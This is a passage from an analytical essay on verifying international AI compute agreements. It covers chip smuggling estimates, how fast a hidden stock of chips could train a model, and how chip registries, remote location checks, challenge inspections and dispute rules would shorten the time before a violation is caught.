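Smugglers can get large numbers of chips past controls at the point of sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of them. If China joined an agreement, it could declare the smuggled chips, but the verifier would have no sales records to check the declaration against.

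The AI Futures Project makes a similar estimate for a state that prepares to cheat, in a supplement on covert projects to its *Plan A* scenario. It estimates that, if both sides act competently, a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone finds the project later.

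One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million. The scenario predicts that by 2040 it will be possible to be very confident that no covert project exists, because lie detectors and AI audits that protect private information should be available by then. Even without those tools, it predicts with less confidence that the other side would very likely detect a project of that size.

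| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (*Plan A* branch) | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 660,000 (median for smuggling) | 11 hours | 44 days |
| 1 million (Koopmanschap and Barten, after more tracing) | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1.5 million (*Plan A* median) | 5 hours | 19 days |

No search could be quick enough to stop a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on a stock of this size, though a cluster of a million chips would need about a gigawatt of power and would be hard to hide in one place. The evader could instead put 10,000 chips in a building just below the size that satellites can reliably spot, finish in 29 days, and leave the rest in storage, where they draw no power. An evader with this many chips doesn't need to stretch a run to save them, so its only reason to do so is that a smaller site may be harder to find.

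### Why *Plan A* can accept a longer lag

Despite these numbers, the *Plan A* team estimates that its hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The estimate is reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, which puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent, close to the top of the supplement's range.

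The estimate is so much longer because it covers the research that leads to far more capable AI, rather than one training run. That research takes many experiments, which also need chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute, this research would take about six times as long, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. It names the present rate of software progress as the main source of uncertainty.

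A verifier with a lag of two years would therefore do well under *Plan A* and fail completely under the MIRI draft, even if the same 500,000 chips were missing. Both deadlines are reasonable because the agreements are meant to prevent different things. *Plan A* allows AI to advance under joint controls and mainly has to stop one side from secretly overtaking the other. The MIRI draft bans training runs above a fixed size, which an evader with 500,000 chips could reach in less than two hours.

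The ten-year figure depends on assumptions that could fail. Since the plan requires developers to publish their research, new methods would reach the covert project too. The plan is designed so that most of the permitted progress comes from extra compute, which the project can't copy. But if the project found a much more efficient training method, it would finish sooner, and a verifier that had planned for ten years would be too late.

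### Chip registries

A registry records where every chip is and who owns it. It shortens the lag mainly by providing a warning that doesn't depend on what a site looks like, so it helps most against stretched runs, which have the fewest visible signs.

If an evader removes 1,000 chips from a declared site, the chips need 292 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. With a quarterly count and 30 days for confirmation and response, the verifier acts by day 121 at the latest. If the count is annual and on a known date, the evader can take the chips just after one count, finish the run and return them before the next. An annual count at an unpredictable time has a 51 per cent chance of falling early enough for the verifier to stop the run.

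A split run needs more chips, but the evader can take them from more owners. Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP uses 544 chips. If 34 companies each lost 16 chips and could each explain away 20, no company's own count would raise an alarm. A single registry of all losses would show 544 missing, but only if it included chips in small lawful clusters, which the MIRI draft would leave outside monitored facilities.

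Any errors in the first declaration carry over into the registry. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification under *Plan A* is not "trustless", because each side must still trust the other's baseline declarations, the inspectors, the evidence standards and the bodies that settle disputes. The plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, so even complete success would leave about 2 million of 200 million chips uncovered, enough for every project in the table above. A more accurate registry limits new losses, but only production records and searches can reveal chips missing from the first declaration.

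Jurisdiction adds to the problem, because the verifier's records won't cover countries along a smuggling route if they stay outside the agreement. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 540 chips, almost exactly the number in Rahman's network. C4ADS also reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has a web of owners who may have ties to China. A registry may list a company's correct name without showing who controls it.

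### Location checks

A chip registry is current only as of its last count. Some proposals would check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a key built into its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 200 km away.

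Daily checks would cut the interval between counts from months to a day. The verifier could then act by day 31 of the 292-day run, and would miss the end of a 29-day run by only two days. Confirmation and response, which took a quarter of the lag under quarterly counts, would take nearly all of it. Hourly checks would shorten the lag by less than another day.

The checks identify a chip's region better than its building. They would expose chips that had moved to another continent or stopped responding, but not 16 chips moved to a nearby town, so they are weaker against a run split within one region. Inspectors would need to count the chips in person to notice such a move.

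Older chips are the most obvious gap, because many lack the secure hardware to sign a reply. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chips might verify them, but leave open whether such methods cover every case. These chips still matter because about 3,200 of Nvidia's older A100s can do the work of 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Until remote verification works for these chips, inspectors have to count them by hand or bring them into monitored facilities.

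Chips also stop replying for innocent reasons, such as repairs, power cuts and network faults. If one chip in a thousand is silent on an average day, a stock of a million produces 1,000 alarms a day. The verifier could remove most of these by ignoring any silence shorter than 30 days, but that would add 30 days to the lag. The delay is acceptable for a run that lasts 292 days, but the alarm for a 29-day run would come a day after the run ended. A better rule would also count the silent chips, and treat 1,000 that fall silent together at one site as urgent.

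Governments may also object to what daily replies disclose. Daley notes that patterns of chip availability and outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is and how quickly it could mobilise. Combined with satellite images and hiring records, these patterns could reveal a laboratory's development schedule. A government that fears this will ask for fewer or vaguer reports, and each concession lengthens the time between reports or makes the count less precise.

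### Challenge inspections and disputes

Challenge inspections mostly shorten the time needed to confirm a suspected violation, because inspectors need a reason to choose a building. If a run is stretched out at a single site, one visit can be enough, since the unregistered cluster is itself the violation.

A chip registry makes an inspection far more useful at a site of a split run where the cluster is lawful on its own. If the serial numbers there belong to chips that their owner reported as scrapped, inspectors can prove diversion without reconstructing the whole training run. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include challenge inspections and five include both.

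False alarms can cancel the time that inspections save. Suppose registries and location checks produce 200 serious discrepancies a year, one of them a real violation, and the agreement allows 18 visits, as New START did for the United States and Russia. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 9 per cent chance of visiting the right site. Inspectors therefore have to resolve most discrepancies with a phone call, a document or a photograph of the missing chip, and should keep their visits for the rest.

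Disputes are harder to avoid, since the two sides may disagree about what would count as proof. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

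He expects the same arguments over compute, including how large a run a verifier must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, and how it should add up the parts of a split run. If the parties leave these questions until a suspicion arises, the accused government can raise them one at a time while the chips keep working. If the verifier finds a two-year run in its third month, a 60-day dispute still leaves time to stop it. But if 1,000 chips can reach the limit in 117 days and the last quarterly count was 90 days ago, the run can finish before the dispute ends. An evader who expects slow procedures therefore has a reason to use more chips and finish sooner.

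Daley recommends a rapid challenge process and escalating consequences, such as extra inspections and then the loss of market access. The parties could also agree to shut down a suspected site temporarily, so that the run can't advance while they argue. The MIRI draft already requires owners to switch off hardware in monitored facilities if inspectors can't verify what it is doing. But a 60-day shutdown would cost a wrongly accused owner of 1,000 chips about $3 million at a rental price of, say, $2 per chip-hour, and governments could use false accusations to disrupt a rival's laboratories. Compensating cleared owners and limiting how many sites one party can have shut down at a time would make the rule easier to accept.

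Building and equipping a site also takes time, and someone may notice the work before training starts.
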